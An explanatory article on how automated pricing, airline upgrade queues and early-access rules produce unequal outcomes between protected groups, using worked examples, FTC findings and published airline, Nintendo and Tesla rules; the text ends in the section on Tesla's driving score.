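# Automated pricing, upgrades and early access as cases of algorithmic discrimination

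## What is an allocation decision, and when does it discriminate?

An allocation decision gives one customer a price, benefit or place that another does not get. Companies increasingly use software to decide what price a customer sees, who receives a coupon, who moves to a better seat and who may try a product before it goes on sale. Shop assistants, gate agents and marketing departments once made these choices by hand. The software usually ranks customers by loyalty, past spending or expected profit. Its decisions can be cases of algorithmic discrimination because the results can differ by race, sex, age or disability, even when the software uses none of these characteristics as inputs.

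### Three ordinary systems

An airline with an empty seat in first class has to decide who gets it. Delta's guide to its loyalty program, *Get to Know Medallion Status*, lists eight factors that rank passengers for a free upgrade, in this order: loyalty tier (Diamond, Platinum, Gold or Silver), the cabin paid for, "Million Miler" status for lifetime flying, type of fare, holding a particular American Express card, travel on an employer's corporate contract, qualifying spending in the current calendar year, and time of the request. Each factor matters only between passengers who tie on all the earlier ones, so a Gold member who has spent $9,000 since January ranks below a Platinum member who has spent $500. First-class upgrades can clear as early as five days before departure for Diamond and Platinum members, three days for Gold and one day for Silver. Passengers on the cheapest fares cannot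 join the queue. The others get either a confirmed seat or a place on the standby list.

A software company choosing beta testers for an unfinished product faces a similar choice, with fewer settled conventions. Suppose it has 50,000 volunteers and 500 places. Its system might use how long each person has held an account, how often they use the product, what device they own, what they have bought and whether they have ever reported a fault. The company will rank the people most likely to file useful reports first if it wants to find bugs, or the biggest spenders first if early access is a reward. Either way, the system sends 500 invitations and the other volunteers hear nothing.

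A grocery app deciding who sees a discount uses purchases linked to a loyalty card, the time since the last order and perhaps the products a shopper has looked at. It may rank people by expected response, meaning how much more each is likely to spend with the coupon than without it. The app then shows some shoppers a lower price and others the full price. *When Pricing Gets Personal* (Hamilton, Collins and Olsen, 2026), a guide for antitrust lawyers, describes pricing tools that leave regular customers out of promotions as unnecessary and send discount codes to infrequent buyers or those "at risk" of leaving. The grocer's most loyal customers may well get the lowest priority, whereas the airline's get the highest.

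### What the company is trying to estimate

Willingness to pay is the highest price at which a person would still buy. Suppose a bottle of shampoo costs a shop $4 to supply, and Ana would pay up to $10 for it and Ben up to $6. If the shop has to pick one price, it earns $6 by charging $10, when only Ana buys, and $4 by charging $6, when both do. It therefore charges $10, and Ben goes without. If it could charge each of them their limit, it would earn $8 and Ben would get his shampoo, though neither would pay less than their limit. Sellers don't observe these limits directly, so they have to infer them from what people bought before, where they live or what device they carry, and the inference can be wrong.

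Customer lifetime value is a forecast of the total profit a company will earn from one customer. In its simplest form it multiplies each future year's profit by the chance that the customer is still around. A shopper who yields $40 of profit in the first year, with a 75 percent chance of returning each year after that, is worth 40 + 30 + 22.50 and so on, which comes to $160. If the chance of returning is only 50 percent, the same shopper is worth $80. (Working forecasts also count distant profits for less than near ones.)

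Companies use willingness to pay mostly to set prices, because it concerns a single sale. Lifetime value covers the whole customer relationship, so it suits decisions about perks such as seats and invitations. The two estimates can favor opposite treatment of the same person, because a devoted customer is worth a great deal over the years but would often also accept a higher price. A company that acts on that willingness imposes a loyalty penalty, meaning that existing customers get a higher price or worse terms than new ones.

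### Personalized prices, dynamic prices and price tests

Personalized pricing means setting a price or discount for a person using data about that person. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, defines it more narrowly, as using that data to set prices according to what the company believes the consumer is willing to spend. One example in the FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) is a grocery chain that charges a delivery customer more for milk because its data show several children in the household.

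Under dynamic pricing, prices change with supply and demand but are the same for everyone at a given moment. For example, an airline may raise a fare as the plane fills. In a price test, the seller shows different prices to randomly chosen customers to learn how they respond. A web shop might show $9 to half its visitors and $11 to the other half, then compare sales.

Hamilton and colleagues distinguish dynamic from personalized pricing by the inputs. Dynamic pricing uses market conditions, while personalized pricing uses a person's own data. Customers, however, see only the resulting price. *Personalised Pricing* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes a traveler who looks at an airfare, comes back later and finds it higher. The plane may have filled up in the meantime, or the airline may have taken the first visit as a sign that the traveler is serious about buying. Price tests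 create the same uncertainty. In an early incident the paper recounts, Amazon customers who deleted their cookies saw the price of DVDs drop, and it looked as if the store was charging existing customers more than new ones. Amazon said that it had been testing different prices and had not adjusted them to customers' demographics, and it refunded the people who had paid extra.

The choice of term is also political. Critics and regulators use "surveillance pricing" to mean personalized pricing that relies on collected personal data. Novak (2026), in *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?*, treats surveillance pricing and personalized pricing as one practice and observes that people who want a more neutral term prefer "personalized". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that Maryland uses "dynamic pricing" in its legislation on data-driven personal prices,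 while California and Illinois use "surveillance pricing" and New York uses "personalized algorithmic pricing". "Dynamic pricing" in a Maryland statute therefore does not necessarily mean that everybody sees the same price.

Insurance premiums and interest rates vary from one buyer to the next because the expected cost of serving each buyer varies, so the FTC distinguishes insurance and credit from markets where people expect everyone to pay the same price.

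### "Price discrimination" in the economist's sense

Economists call many of these practices price discrimination, and they use the term neutrally. The usual textbook definition is selling the same thing to different people at different prices. Varian (1987), in *Price Discrimination*, a survey of the theory, found this unsatisfactory because a higher price may only cover a higher cost of delivery. A uniform price may also hide a difference in cost, as when a shop charges nearby and distant customers the same amount with delivery included. He preferred George Stigler's definition, which is selling similar goods at prices that are in different ratios to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Stigler's example was a book sold for $15 in hardcover and $5 in paperback, a larger gap than the cost of the binding would explain.

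In 1920 the economist A. C. Pigou divided price discrimination into three degrees. His labels are still in use, although Glenn Ellison, teaching the subject at MIT in 2022, called them terrible names that convey nothing and are in the wrong order. He reordered them by how much the seller knows about the buyer.

In first-degree price discrimination, the seller knows the most each buyer would pay and charges exactly that, as in the imagined sale to Ana and Ben. No real seller achieves this, though personalized pricing gets closer to it as data improve.

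In second-degree price discrimination the seller knows nothing about the individual and offers everyone the same menu, from which buyers sort themselves. Ellison's example is the iPhone 14, at $799 with 128 gigabytes of storage and $1,099 with 512, when a separate 512-gigabyte flash drive costs about $50. People who care a lot about storage, or little about money, identify themselves by choosing the expensive version. (Pigou had something else in mind, a step-by-step approximation to the price per person, as Sibly (2008) notes. The menu is what modern textbooks mean.)

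Third-degree price discrimination is a price per group. The seller can observe some trait, such as age, country or a student card, and sets one price for each category. At a theater near MIT, students pay around $10 for a seat that costs Ellison $72. The theory behind this is compact. A seller without close rivals earns most from a group when

(p − c) / p = 1 / e

where p is the price, c is the marginal cost and e is the group's price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which its purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. If c is $12, a group with an elasticity of 4 should pay $16 and a group with an elasticity of 2 should pay $24. People who walk away easily get the lower price.

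According to Varian, any of these schemes requires some market power, a way to sort customers, and a way to prevent resale. Ellison tells of an Italian supermarket that failed to prevent resale. It gave shoppers over 60 a 20 percent discount, and after about a year discovered that local pensioners had made a business of buying groceries for younger neighbors and splitting the savings. Upgraded seats and hotel rooms are much harder to pass on, which helps explain why travel companies differentiate so freely between customers.

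Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius observe that a loyalty program can be either a menu or a price per group. If past purchases earn everyone the same discount on future ones, the program is a quantity discount spread over time, and so a menu. Once the company builds a profile of each member and bases offers on it, the program becomes a price per group, and with enough detail in the profiles the groups shrink toward individuals.

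None of this amounts to discrimination in the legal or moral sense. Student and senior discounts are textbook price discrimination, and few people object to them. To avoid ambiguity, *The Economics of Big Data and Differential Pricing* (White House, 2015) uses the phrase "differential pricing". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, uses "differentiation" for the neutral idea and keeps "discrimination" for what is objectionable or illegal. But economic theory provides no boundary between the two. If women were less sensitive than men to the price of a restaurant meal, the formula above would give them a higher price. Ellison remarks that such a surcharge would be considered completely inappropriate, and admits he does not quite know why discounts for some are acceptable when extra charges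 for others are not.

### Discrimination in the legal sense

The law usually draws the boundary with a list of protected characteristics, which are traits such as race, sex, age or disability on which it restricts unequal treatment. A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a protected characteristic. Postcode is the standard example, because in many cities people of different ethnic backgrounds live in different districts. A person's postcode therefore gives a system information about their ethnicity, whether or not anyone intended it.

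Disparate treatment, which European law calls direct discrimination, is treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination in Europe, occurs when a neutral rule burdens one protected group more than others without adequate justification. Either can involve a proxy, such as a postcode. A company that selects a postcode to keep out members of one ethnic group is still treating people differently because of ethnicity. A company that uses the postcode to estimate delivery costs has no such purpose, so whether it discriminates depends on the rule's effects and whether the reason for it is good enough.

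Delta's upgrade list can be free of disparate treatment and still raise the question of disparate impact. None of its eight factors is a protected characteristic. A man and a woman with the same record take the same place in the queue, so there is no disparate treatment as long as nobody chose the factors to favor one sex. Suppose a flight has 12 empty seats in first class and an upgrade list of 40 men and 40 women. Sixteen of the men but only 8 of the women hold Gold status or higher, because more of the men have jobs that send them flying at an employer's expense. All 12 seats go to those 24 people. If the seats fall evenly among them, men get 8 and women get 4, so a man on the list had a 20 percent chance of moving up and a woman had a 10 percent chance. A similar gap could arise for passengers whose disability makes frequent flying difficult.

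Whether such a gap counts as disparate impact depends on the last part of the definition, the justification. The airline could reply that it rewards the people who bring in the most revenue because it wants to keep them. Someone might accept that aim and still question a particular factor. Corporate travel ranks above current-year spending in the list, so a passenger on an employer's contract outranks an otherwise equal member who has spent more that year. If fewer women travel on such contracts, this factor widens the gap even though it does not measure the member's own spending. How far a private seller has to answer such questions in court depends on the country and the industry.

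Some unequal results fall outside these concepts. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that most non-discrimination statutes do not cover a system that sorts people into new classes unconnected to any protected characteristic, even if the sorting deepens social inequality. Income is an older category, but it is rarely protected either. The office-supply store Staples once charged online visitors less if they lived within 20 miles of a competitor's shop. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that, as an unintended result, lower-income customers paid more on average.

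### Unequal individuals and unequal groups

Two people can pay different prices even when the groups they belong to pay the same on average. In the web shop's price test, one visitor pays $9 and her neighbor $11, but because chance assigns the prices, the averages for men and women will both be very close to $10 with enough visitors. Conversely, on the imagined flight, any two passengers with identical records are treated identically, yet average outcomes differ widely between the groups.

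Prices can differ between groups even when a company uses no personal data. The FTC notes that rideshare fares can differ between adjoining neighborhoods because of local supply and demand. If the people in those neighborhoods differ in ethnic background, the average fare will differ by ethnicity too. There are therefore three separate questions: whether a price differs between people, whether it differs because of personal data, and whether it differs between protected groups.

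Price parity requires that comparable members of two groups face the same prices, so it depends on who counts as comparable. An upgrade list treats men and women alike if passengers are comparable when they have the same loyalty status, but not if they are comparable when they bought the same fare for the same flight, because the men on that flight more often have the status that moves them up the list. Both definitions are in use, and people who disagree about whether a system is fair sometimes disagree only about which one to apply. Later debates express these definitions as formulas.

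The same choice shapes an audit, a test that compares how a system treats people who differ in a chosen respect. An auditor who submits two passenger records to the upgrade system, identical except for sex, will find that both rank the same, which is good evidence that sex does not enter the ranking. The auditor will see the difference between 20 percent and 10 percent only by counting the men and women in first class.

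## How do loyalty, spending and expected profit create gaps between groups?

On the imagined flight, the airline upgraded women half as often as men, although its ranking took no account of sex. A gap like that builds up over four steps. The company collects data about its customers. A model, meaning a formula fitted to past records, uses the data to predict something about each customer, such as next year's spending. A rule turns the prediction into an offer. The customers' reactions to the offer then become data for the next prediction.

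### From data to offer

Loyalty programs supply much of the data. When a shopper scans a card on every visit, the store gets a continuous purchase history under one name. At Kroger, one of the largest US grocery chains, the program covers more than 95 percent of purchases, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Kroger uses 'income predictor' to shape pricing, investigation finds*. In *The Loyalty Trap*, Levine and Nguyen (2025) describe a 62-page profile of one Kroger customer that includes guesses about income, gender, household size and education. Both are former FTC officials, and their report argues that states should rein in loyalty programs, but the profile itself came to light through an investigation by Consumer Reports, a consumer organization. They also report that the department store Macy's collects customers' ethnic origin, a protected characteristic that it therefore doesn't need to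 guess.

Many sellers buy the software for the later steps from specialist firms. In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight of these firms to hand over documents. Its staff's first findings, published in January 2025, draw on documents from six of them: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, Revionics, Bloomreach and PROS (FTC, 2025). Together the six had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops, hardware stores and online casinos. Some of their tools calculate a price for a group of stores or a single buyer. Others sort customers into segments that receive different promotions, or change the order in which a shopper sees products.

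The staff found that the tools use much more than purchase records. They can record a shopper's location, device type, browser, language setting and small actions such as how far the shopper scrolls down a page. From such data, companies can infer that a shopper who sorts products from cheapest to most expensive may be short of money, or that one who chooses fast delivery for infant formula may be a hurried parent who will not compare prices. Further data come from loyalty platforms, reservation systems, customer-support records and data brokers (companies that trade in personal data). Some tools merge all this into one profile per person. A retailer can then sort the profiles by how recently and how often people buy, by the total revenue it expects from them, or by "loyalty", which in some of the suppliers' documents means only purchase frequency and total spending.

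These findings establish much more about what the tools can do than about how sellers use them. The staff's examples are hypothetical, and some suppliers objected that their products do not set individual prices. The published summaries do not compare prices or offers between protected groups. Several suppliers credited their tools with revenue growth of 2 to 5 percent, but they have an interest in reporting high figures. The FTC announced that its commissioners voted 3 to 2 to release the findings. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, dissented because he wanted the staff to finish a full report first. Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* that in October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Delta, to disclose how they use personal data in pricing.

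The prediction step can be simple. *Modelling customer lifetime-value in the retail banking industry* (2023) compares a machine-learning model with a baseline that divides a bank's customers into segments. The baseline counts how often customers moved between segments and gives each segment the average value of its members. Suppose customers in a lower segment bring the bank $20 in profit a year, those in a higher segment bring $100, and 10 percent of the lower segment move up each year. The expected profit next year from a customer now in the lower segment is then 0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $100, or $28.

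That 10 percent reflects moves made under the bank's old policies. If people moved up mainly by getting a credit card, and the bank used to refuse cards to residents of certain districts, few of those residents will have moved up. A model that uses the district will then forecast a low value for everyone who lives there, as if they had never wanted a card. The paper warns that a model trained on historical data may reproduce its biases, and it advises against features that target protected groups, even indirectly.

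### A spending threshold with no group field

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 customers, 700 in group A and 300 in group B, and upgrades everyone who spent at least $2,000 last year. Twenty percent of group A (140 people) and 5 percent of group B (15 people) qualify. Group B makes up 30 percent of the customers but about 10 percent of those upgraded (15 of 155).

Now the company deletes the column that records each customer's group. The same 155 people still pass, because the rule only compares spending with $2,000. The only change is that the company can no longer count how many of them belong to B.

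Fewer members of B reach $2,000 partly because spending depends on income. One household buys all its groceries at the store and spends $1,500 a year. Another spends $6,000 a year on groceries, $2,000 of it at the store. The first household is the loyal one in the ordinary sense, but the second gets the upgrade. Past exclusion has the same effect. An employee whose firm never gave her the jobs that involve travel has no flights on her record, and the airline's system can't distinguish her from someone who prefers to stay at home.

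The size of the gap also depends on where the company sets the spending threshold. If spending follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups (on a logarithmic scale, since a few people spend enormous sums), the figures of 20 and 5 percent determine how far apart the two curves are, which is enough to calculate the gap at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Share of A upgraded | Share of B upgraded | People upgraded (A and B) | B's share of upgrades |
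|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 21% | 350 and 63 | 15% |
| As in the example | 20% | 5% | 140 and 15 | 10% |
| High | 5% | 0.7% | 35 and 2 | 5% |

With the low threshold, a member of A is a little over twice as likely as a member of B to get the upgrade, and with the high one about seven times as likely, although nobody's spending has changed. The relative gap widens as the perk becomes more exclusive. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) points out that when a company acts only on customers with high scores, comparing average scores between groups can mislead, and that the useful comparison is within the range of scores where the company gives out the benefit.

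### How proxies carry the group back in

The threshold rule used a single variable and ignored the group field, so deleting that field would not affect its decisions. A model may use hundreds of variables. If group is one of them, deleting it changes the model's decisions by an amount that depends on which proxies for group remain.

Suppose that group A makes up 70 percent of a company's customers and group B the rest, and that 90 percent of A live in the north of the city and 90 percent of B in the south. Members of A spend $1,000 a year on average and members of B spend $600, wherever they live. A model that uses the group field predicts $1,000 for A and $600 for B. A model that uses the postcode instead predicts the average for each district, $982 in the north and $682 in the south. The average prediction is then $952 for A and $712 for B, so $240 of the original $400 gap remains. If the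 company adds a second variable that differs between the groups, the model can separate them more accurately and more of the gap returns.

The company's predictions are right on average for each district, and B does spend less, but they are wrong for many individuals. The 30 members of B who live in the north get a prediction $382 above their group's average. The 70 members of A who live in the south get one $318 below theirs, because of neighbors whose spending has nothing to do with their own.

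*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a way to detect this. The analyst fits the model with and without the protected characteristic, then checks whether the weight on the suspect variable changes. In the example, living in the north has a weight of about $300 without the protected characteristic and zero with it, so the postcode was a proxy for the group.

A proxy can also be a combination of facts that reveal little separately. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites a name on a résumé, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history, which reveals it only as a whole. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) uses the terms "simple" and "complex" for these two kinds of proxy. It reports that practitioners tend to grade proxies as low, medium or high but have no agreed way to set the thresholds, so one company may delete a variable that another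 keeps.

Removing demographic features from a system can do little to reduce bias in practice. Facebook's advertising tools took an advertiser's list of existing customers and found other users who resembled them. Facebook built one version, Special Ad Audiences, without demographic features. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) found that this version could produce audiences about as biased as those the ordinary version produced from the same starting list. The test concerned who sees an advertisement, and Facebook's system has changed since, but many companies also choose whom to reward by looking for people who resemble their best customers.

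Several inputs in the FTC staff's findings could work as proxies. In one of the staff's examples, a financial company shows different credit cards or money-transfer services to a visitor in the United States whose browser is set to Spanish, and language is closely tied to national origin. The House Oversight Committee (2026), in a letter asking the ride-hailing company Lyft for its pricing records, lists device type and battery life among the data that sellers use to set individual prices. People with old phones and weak batteries probably tend to have less money. Payment method could be a similar proxy, because banks check applicants' credit before approving them for an airline credit card. An upgrade list that favors cardholders, as Delta's does, therefore favors people with good credit records.

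Sometimes the postcode itself determines the service a customer gets. In December 2024 the attorney general of Washington, DC, sued Amazon, alleging that since 2022 it had secretly excluded two postcodes from its fastest Prime delivery service while charging some 48,000 members there the full membership price. ABC News reported that both areas are predominantly Black. Amazon cited crime and the safety of its drivers, and said that it always tells customers at checkout when to expect an order. The effect on members in those postcodes is the same whatever Amazon's motive. The city is suing for deception under consumer-protection law, so it does not have to prove discrimination to win.

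### Fewer alternatives and thinner records

People with little money can still be willing to pay a high price, because what a customer will pay in one shop depends on what it would cost to buy the item elsewhere. Suppose a rival shop sells a product for $6. A driver who passes the rival on the way home will pay at most $6 at the first shop. A woman without a car, who would spend $5 on bus fares to reach the rival, will pay up to $11 if she needs the product badly enough. She is less sensitive to price because buying elsewhere costs her more, and a model trained on sales records would classify her that way.

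Sellers can act on this without any information about the individual customer. In another of the FTC staff's hypothetical cases, which resembles the Staples one, an office-supply retailer sets each store's prices by what nearby competitors charge and shows website visitors the prices at their closest store. If a protected group is concentrated in districts with few shops, its members will face higher prices under this rule.

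Other customers lose out because the company knows too little about them. In *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, Tucker (2025) uses the term algorithmic exclusion for harm that arises when a system has too little data about a person to make a prediction. Older people and people with lower incomes are less likely to have broadband or a smartphone, so they produce fewer records. Their records are also harder to join, because matching databases requires a stable identifier such as a phone number. Tucker compares this to a navigation system in a tunnel, where even a perfect map is no help without a signal. An audit can miss the problem if it examines only the people for whom the system returned a score.

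Sapiezynski (2024) reports similar evidence from five field tests and 15 data brokers. Consumers with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be accurate. Consumer Reports' *Inside Kroger's Secret Shopper Profiles* opens with a man in Oregon whose file at the grocery chain was wrong in almost every entry. He is one customer, so the field tests are better evidence about how errors are distributed.

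Small groups also have a statistical disadvantage. If the true response rate to an offer is 5 percent in every group, the observed rate among 10,000 members of a large group will nearly always lie between 4.6 and 5.4 percent, but among 100 members of a small group it could easily be anywhere from 1 to 9 percent. A company that stops making the offer to any group below 4 percent will almost never drop the large group, but it has about a one in four chance of dropping the small one through bad luck.

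### How offers produce the data that justify them

If a company underestimates a group by chance and stops making it offers, it learns nothing more about how those customers would have responded, so the low estimate tends to stand. If it overestimates a group, it makes the offers, sees the poor response and stops. Over time, undeserved exclusions therefore accumulate. The software company with 50,000 volunteers could make this mistake if it assumed that owners of old phones write poor fault reports. It would never invite them, so it would never receive a report that proved it wrong.

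Perks based on spending create a feedback loop. Carla and Dev, two invented travelers, each spend about $1,900 a year with the same airline, which grants status at $2,000. One year, a trip to a wedding brings Carla's spending to $2,100. Her new status gives her better seats and free bags, so she stops using other airlines and spends $2,200 a year after that. Dev stays at $1,900. After five years, Carla's lifetime value looks well above Dev's, and a model would justifiably rank her higher, though the difference began with one wedding trip. If members of one group more often start just below the threshold, more of them will be in Dev's position.

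There is some evidence that membership changes behavior. Levine and Nguyen report that McDonald's told investors its average customer visits 10.5 times in the year before joining the loyalty program and 26 times in the year after. Part of that rise must come from people who joined because they already expected to visit more often, so the figure overstates the program's effect. Levine and Nguyen also describe a loop in which customers who engage more give up more data, which companies use to refine the rewards that keep them engaged. Customers who never joined are outside that loop. A company can break the loop by making some offers at random, as in a price test, though a few will go to people who waste them.

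### Why the gap can run in either direction

None of this determines which group benefits more. In the first example, the 155 top spenders received an upgrade. Suppose the same company's marketing department used that list to exclude them from a discount offered to everyone else, as the grocery app might do with its regulars. The discount would go to 560 of the 700 members of A (80 percent) and 285 of the 300 members of B (95 percent). The data and predictions are the same as for the upgrade, but the gap now favors B.

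Whether companies treat their regular customers this way is disputed. ConsumerAffairs' *Starbucks rewards may be costing loyal customers more* reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, found in his own Starbucks data that he received fewer promotions the more often he bought. Starbucks replied that it tailors offers to preferences and purchase history, does not penalize people for what they spend, and had reduced the number of offers to all members. If that reduction happened while Fowler was buying more coffee, it would produce the same pattern, and one customer's data cannot separate the two explanations. Two loyalty specialists told Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, that they would not recommend treating loyal customers worse than others, but their advice is not evidence of what retailers do.

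Using income to personalize prices can also help or hurt poorer customers. It can bring them in at a lower price, as it did when Ben bought his shampoo. But ConsumerAffairs reported that Kroger used predicted income to help decide who received premium discounts, and warned that low-income shoppers could miss the best prices. WCRZ's *You scan your loyalty card at checkout to save $1.30 on coffee* quotes Kroger's response that demographic data help customers receive relevant coupons. Both accounts can be true, since a coupon for an expensive brand is more relevant to someone who can afford the brand.

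*Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (Strack and Yang, 2025) models a seller who faces two protected groups, one of which is willing to pay more and reacts less to price. In the paper, this could be the richer group or the group with worse alternatives, so a seller who charges it more may be burdening the advantaged or the disadvantaged. In a real city, both effects operate at once. The woman without a car can pay less for a product because her income is low, but she would pay more for it at the nearest shop because going elsewhere means paying bus fare. The price she sees depends on which effect is larger in the seller's data.

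## Who gets the seat upgrade or the early access?

Airlines publish more of their ranking rules than most sellers do, because travelers will try to earn a status tier only if they know its benefits. Outsiders can therefore work out what kinds of passengers an upgrade list favors, even though passenger records are private.

### How airlines rank passengers

According to Delta's *Upgrades for Medallion Members*, the seventh factor in ranking upgrade requests is a member's qualifying spending this year. Delta groups this spending in steps of $100, up to $200,000, so two otherwise equal Platinum members with $9,010 and $9,090 tie, and the earlier request ranks higher.

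United's *MileagePlus Flight Upgrades* puts members of Global Services, an invitation-only tier, first. Passengers who pay with miles or with PlusPoints, a credit for United's higher tiers, come next, followed by free requests in order of status. United breaks ties by fare class, then by whether the passenger has a premium United credit card, an employer with a United contract, and $25,000 in annual spending on a United card, and finally by time of request. The order of American Airlines' airport upgrade list depends on status, type of upgrade and the Loyalty Points a member has earned over the past 12 months.

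American Airlines used to let members in its lower tiers choose which flights to request upgrades on, and some saved their requests for the trips they cared about. It then began requesting upgrades for every status holder automatically. The Points Guy, a travel site, expected this to make upgrades harder to get for Gold and Platinum members on busy flights. The change also removed a rough measure of how much each passenger wanted the seat.

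Some of Delta's upgrade conditions depend on the passenger's household. One companion on the same booking can share a member's upgrade. With two or more companions, nobody is eligible unless everyone on the booking has status with Delta or a partner airline. A Gold member flying with her two small children therefore loses the eligibility she would have if she flew alone. She could book herself separately from them, if she knew the rule and was willing to. The upgrade priority that comes with Delta's most expensive credit card applies only to the "Basic" card member, who holds the account, and not to a spouse with a second card on it. Whether these rules affect women more than men depends on who travels with the children and who opens the accounts, and Delta publishes figures on neither.

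### When the seat is for sale

Free upgrades compete with possible sales, so an airline's published upgrade ranking applies to the seats it hasn't sold. Delta can withhold or delay seats for free upgrades at its sole discretion. American Airlines' *Complimentary upgrades* describes seats that the airline offers only as paid upgrades or tickets before departure. If they are still empty when passengers reach the airport, American may give them out in order of priority.

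Passengers who use certain credits rank between those who buy upgrades and those who request free ones. Delta ranks its upgrade certificates above free requests, and only members of its two highest tiers can choose the certificates as a benefit. United's miles and PlusPoints work in a similar way. A low-tier member can be first among the free requests and still be behind several other passengers.

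Some airlines auction upgrades. Air Canada invites passengers to bid for a better cabin and accepts or refuses the bids before departure. Suppose two seats are left and four passengers bid $400, $250, $180 and $90. The airline accepts the top two bids and earns $650, without having to consider anyone's loyalty status. An auction favors people who have money to spare or an employer who pays. But it also gives a chance to people who would rank low on loyalty, such as an occasional traveler with a painful hip who would give up other things for a wider seat.

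### From miles flown to money spent

Frequent-flyer programs began by counting how far people flew, but over the past decade or so the large US airlines have moved to counting what people spend. Distance still affects Delta's upgrade order mainly through "Million Miler" status. The travel blog Renés Points (2019) reproduced Delta's 2019 order, in which members who had charged $25,000 in a year to Delta credit cards ranked above others who tied with them on status, fare, card and employer. Delta now breaks those ties by total qualifying spending.

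According to Thrifty Traveler, United members reach the lowest tier in 2026 with 15 flights and 5,000 qualifying points, or with 6,000 points and far fewer flights. They earn roughly one point per dollar spent on tickets.

Suppose one traveler, Elena, flies across the country and back six times a year on $300 tickets to look after her parents, covering 30,000 miles for $1,800. Another, Frank, takes five short business trips at $1,300 each, covering 5,000 miles for $6,500. Only Elena would qualify for status under the 25,000-mile threshold that the large US airlines once used for their lowest tier, while only Frank would qualify under United's current rule.

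The airline has a reason to prefer the second rule. Frank brings in more than three times as much money as Elena and costs less to carry, so his spending is a better guide to his future value than her mileage is to hers. People who pay their own fares and shop around lose out under this rule, and they are likely to have lower incomes than people whose employers pay for their travel.

At American Airlines, the link between elite status and flying has weakened further. The airline replaced its older measures with Loyalty Points in 2022, when Gold required 30,000 points and Executive Platinum 200,000. Card purchases also earn points, and Frequent Miler's *American Airlines AAdvantage Complete Guide* (2025) says a member can reach Executive Platinum without flying. At the usual rate of one point per dollar, that would take $200,000 of purchases on an American Airlines card, which requires a large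 income and a good credit record.

United has also widened the gap between members with and without its card. According to Travel Market Report, ordinary members without one have earned 3 miles per dollar spent on United since April 2026, down from 5. Passengers who redeem miles for an upgrade rank above those who request a free one, so the card improves a traveler's chances by supplying miles and, if it is one of the premium cards, by breaking ties.

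None of the three airlines publishes the income, sex, race or age of the people in each tier, and no public audit compares upgrade rates between such groups. The closest evidence is a national survey from 2001 and 2002, in which the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics found that men made about three-quarters of long-distance business trips. That is consistent with the imagined flight on which men got twice as many upgrades as women, but the survey is old and most of the trips in it were by car. Airlines could count upgrades by age and sex without collecting new data, because US security rules already require them to collect each passenger's date of birth and sex. They would have to estimate race and income.

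### What Delta said about AI and fares

Delta openly ranks passengers by their personal records but insists that it does not price tickets that way. At an investor event in late 2024, its president, Glen Hauenstein, looked forward to a price available "to you, the individual". In July 2025 he told investors that AI software from the Israeli company Fetcherr was helping to set about 3 percent of Delta's domestic fares, and that the airline was aiming for 20 percent by the end of the year.

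US senators Ruben Gallego, Mark Warner and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Delta, worried that it would use the software to charge each passenger as much as that passenger was willing to pay. Delta replied in early August that it had never used, was not testing and did not plan to use any fare product that targets customers "with individualized prices based on personal data". It said the software uses aggregated data to forecast demand for routes and flights, and supports the analysts who set fares.

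If that description is accurate, the AI-assisted fares are dynamic prices, whereas Hauenstein's remark in 2024 described something closer to personalized pricing. The two statements are easier to reconcile if his remark described an ambition that Delta has since disowned, but an outsider cannot tell from the statements alone. A reasonable test would be to have a few hundred volunteers with different histories search for the same flight at the same time. No published audit has done this for Delta by race, sex, age or disability. The FTC's October 2026 orders may produce better evidence. James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that they also went to United and JetBlue.

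Even if the denial is true, fares may still differ between protected groups. Software that forecasts demand accurately will raise fares on flights that fill up before Lunar New Year or Eid, and people who celebrate those holidays are overrepresented on those flights.

### Early access as a reward for past use

When Nintendo announced its Switch 2 console on April 2, 2025, it expected more buyers than it could supply at first. Its US online store invited people to register and gave priority to those who, by that day, had bought at least 12 months of Nintendo Switch Online, the company's paid subscription, and had played for at least 50 hours with the setting that shares play data switched on. Those who qualified received invitations on a first-come, first-served basis.

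A year of the basic subscription cost about $20 in the United States, a small obstacle for anybody who could afford a $450 console. Timing was a larger obstacle, because nobody could acquire a year of membership after hearing the news. That made the rule effective against resellers, who can open many accounts quickly but cannot backdate them. The rule also shut out newcomers, including people who had just saved up for a first console, and players who had refused to share their data. It counted only the purchaser of a subscription, and in a family plan one adult pays for up to eight players, so a teenager who had played every day for years might not have qualified on her own.

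In Japan, Nintendo set similar conditions, excluding hours spent on free games, but chose among qualified applicants by lottery. About 2.2 million people applied, far more than the company could supply at launch. Most enthusiasts can easily reach fifty hours of play, but it is harder for people with a disability that makes controllers tiring to use and for players who own few paid games. Nintendo has published no breakdown of who qualified, and no outside audit exists.

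### Tesla's driving score

A company that hands out unfinished software for cars has a stronger reason to be selective. In September 2021 Tesla let owners who had paid for "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance package that still needed constant supervision, ask to test an early version on public roads. Tesla then scored their driving from the car's own sensors and published the formula:

score = 115.38 − 22.53 × P

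P = 0.683 × 1.014^W × 1.127^H × 1.020^T × 1.001^F × 1.318^D

P is a forecast of collisions. W is the number of forward-collision warnings per 1,000 miles, H the percentage of braking that is hard, T the percentage of turning that is aggressive, and F the percentage of time spent too close to the car in front. D is 1 if the car had switched off its Autopilot system because the driver ignored warnings, and 0 otherwise. A driver scores 100 if all five measures are zero, and about 96 if 2 percent of her braking is hard and the other four are zero.

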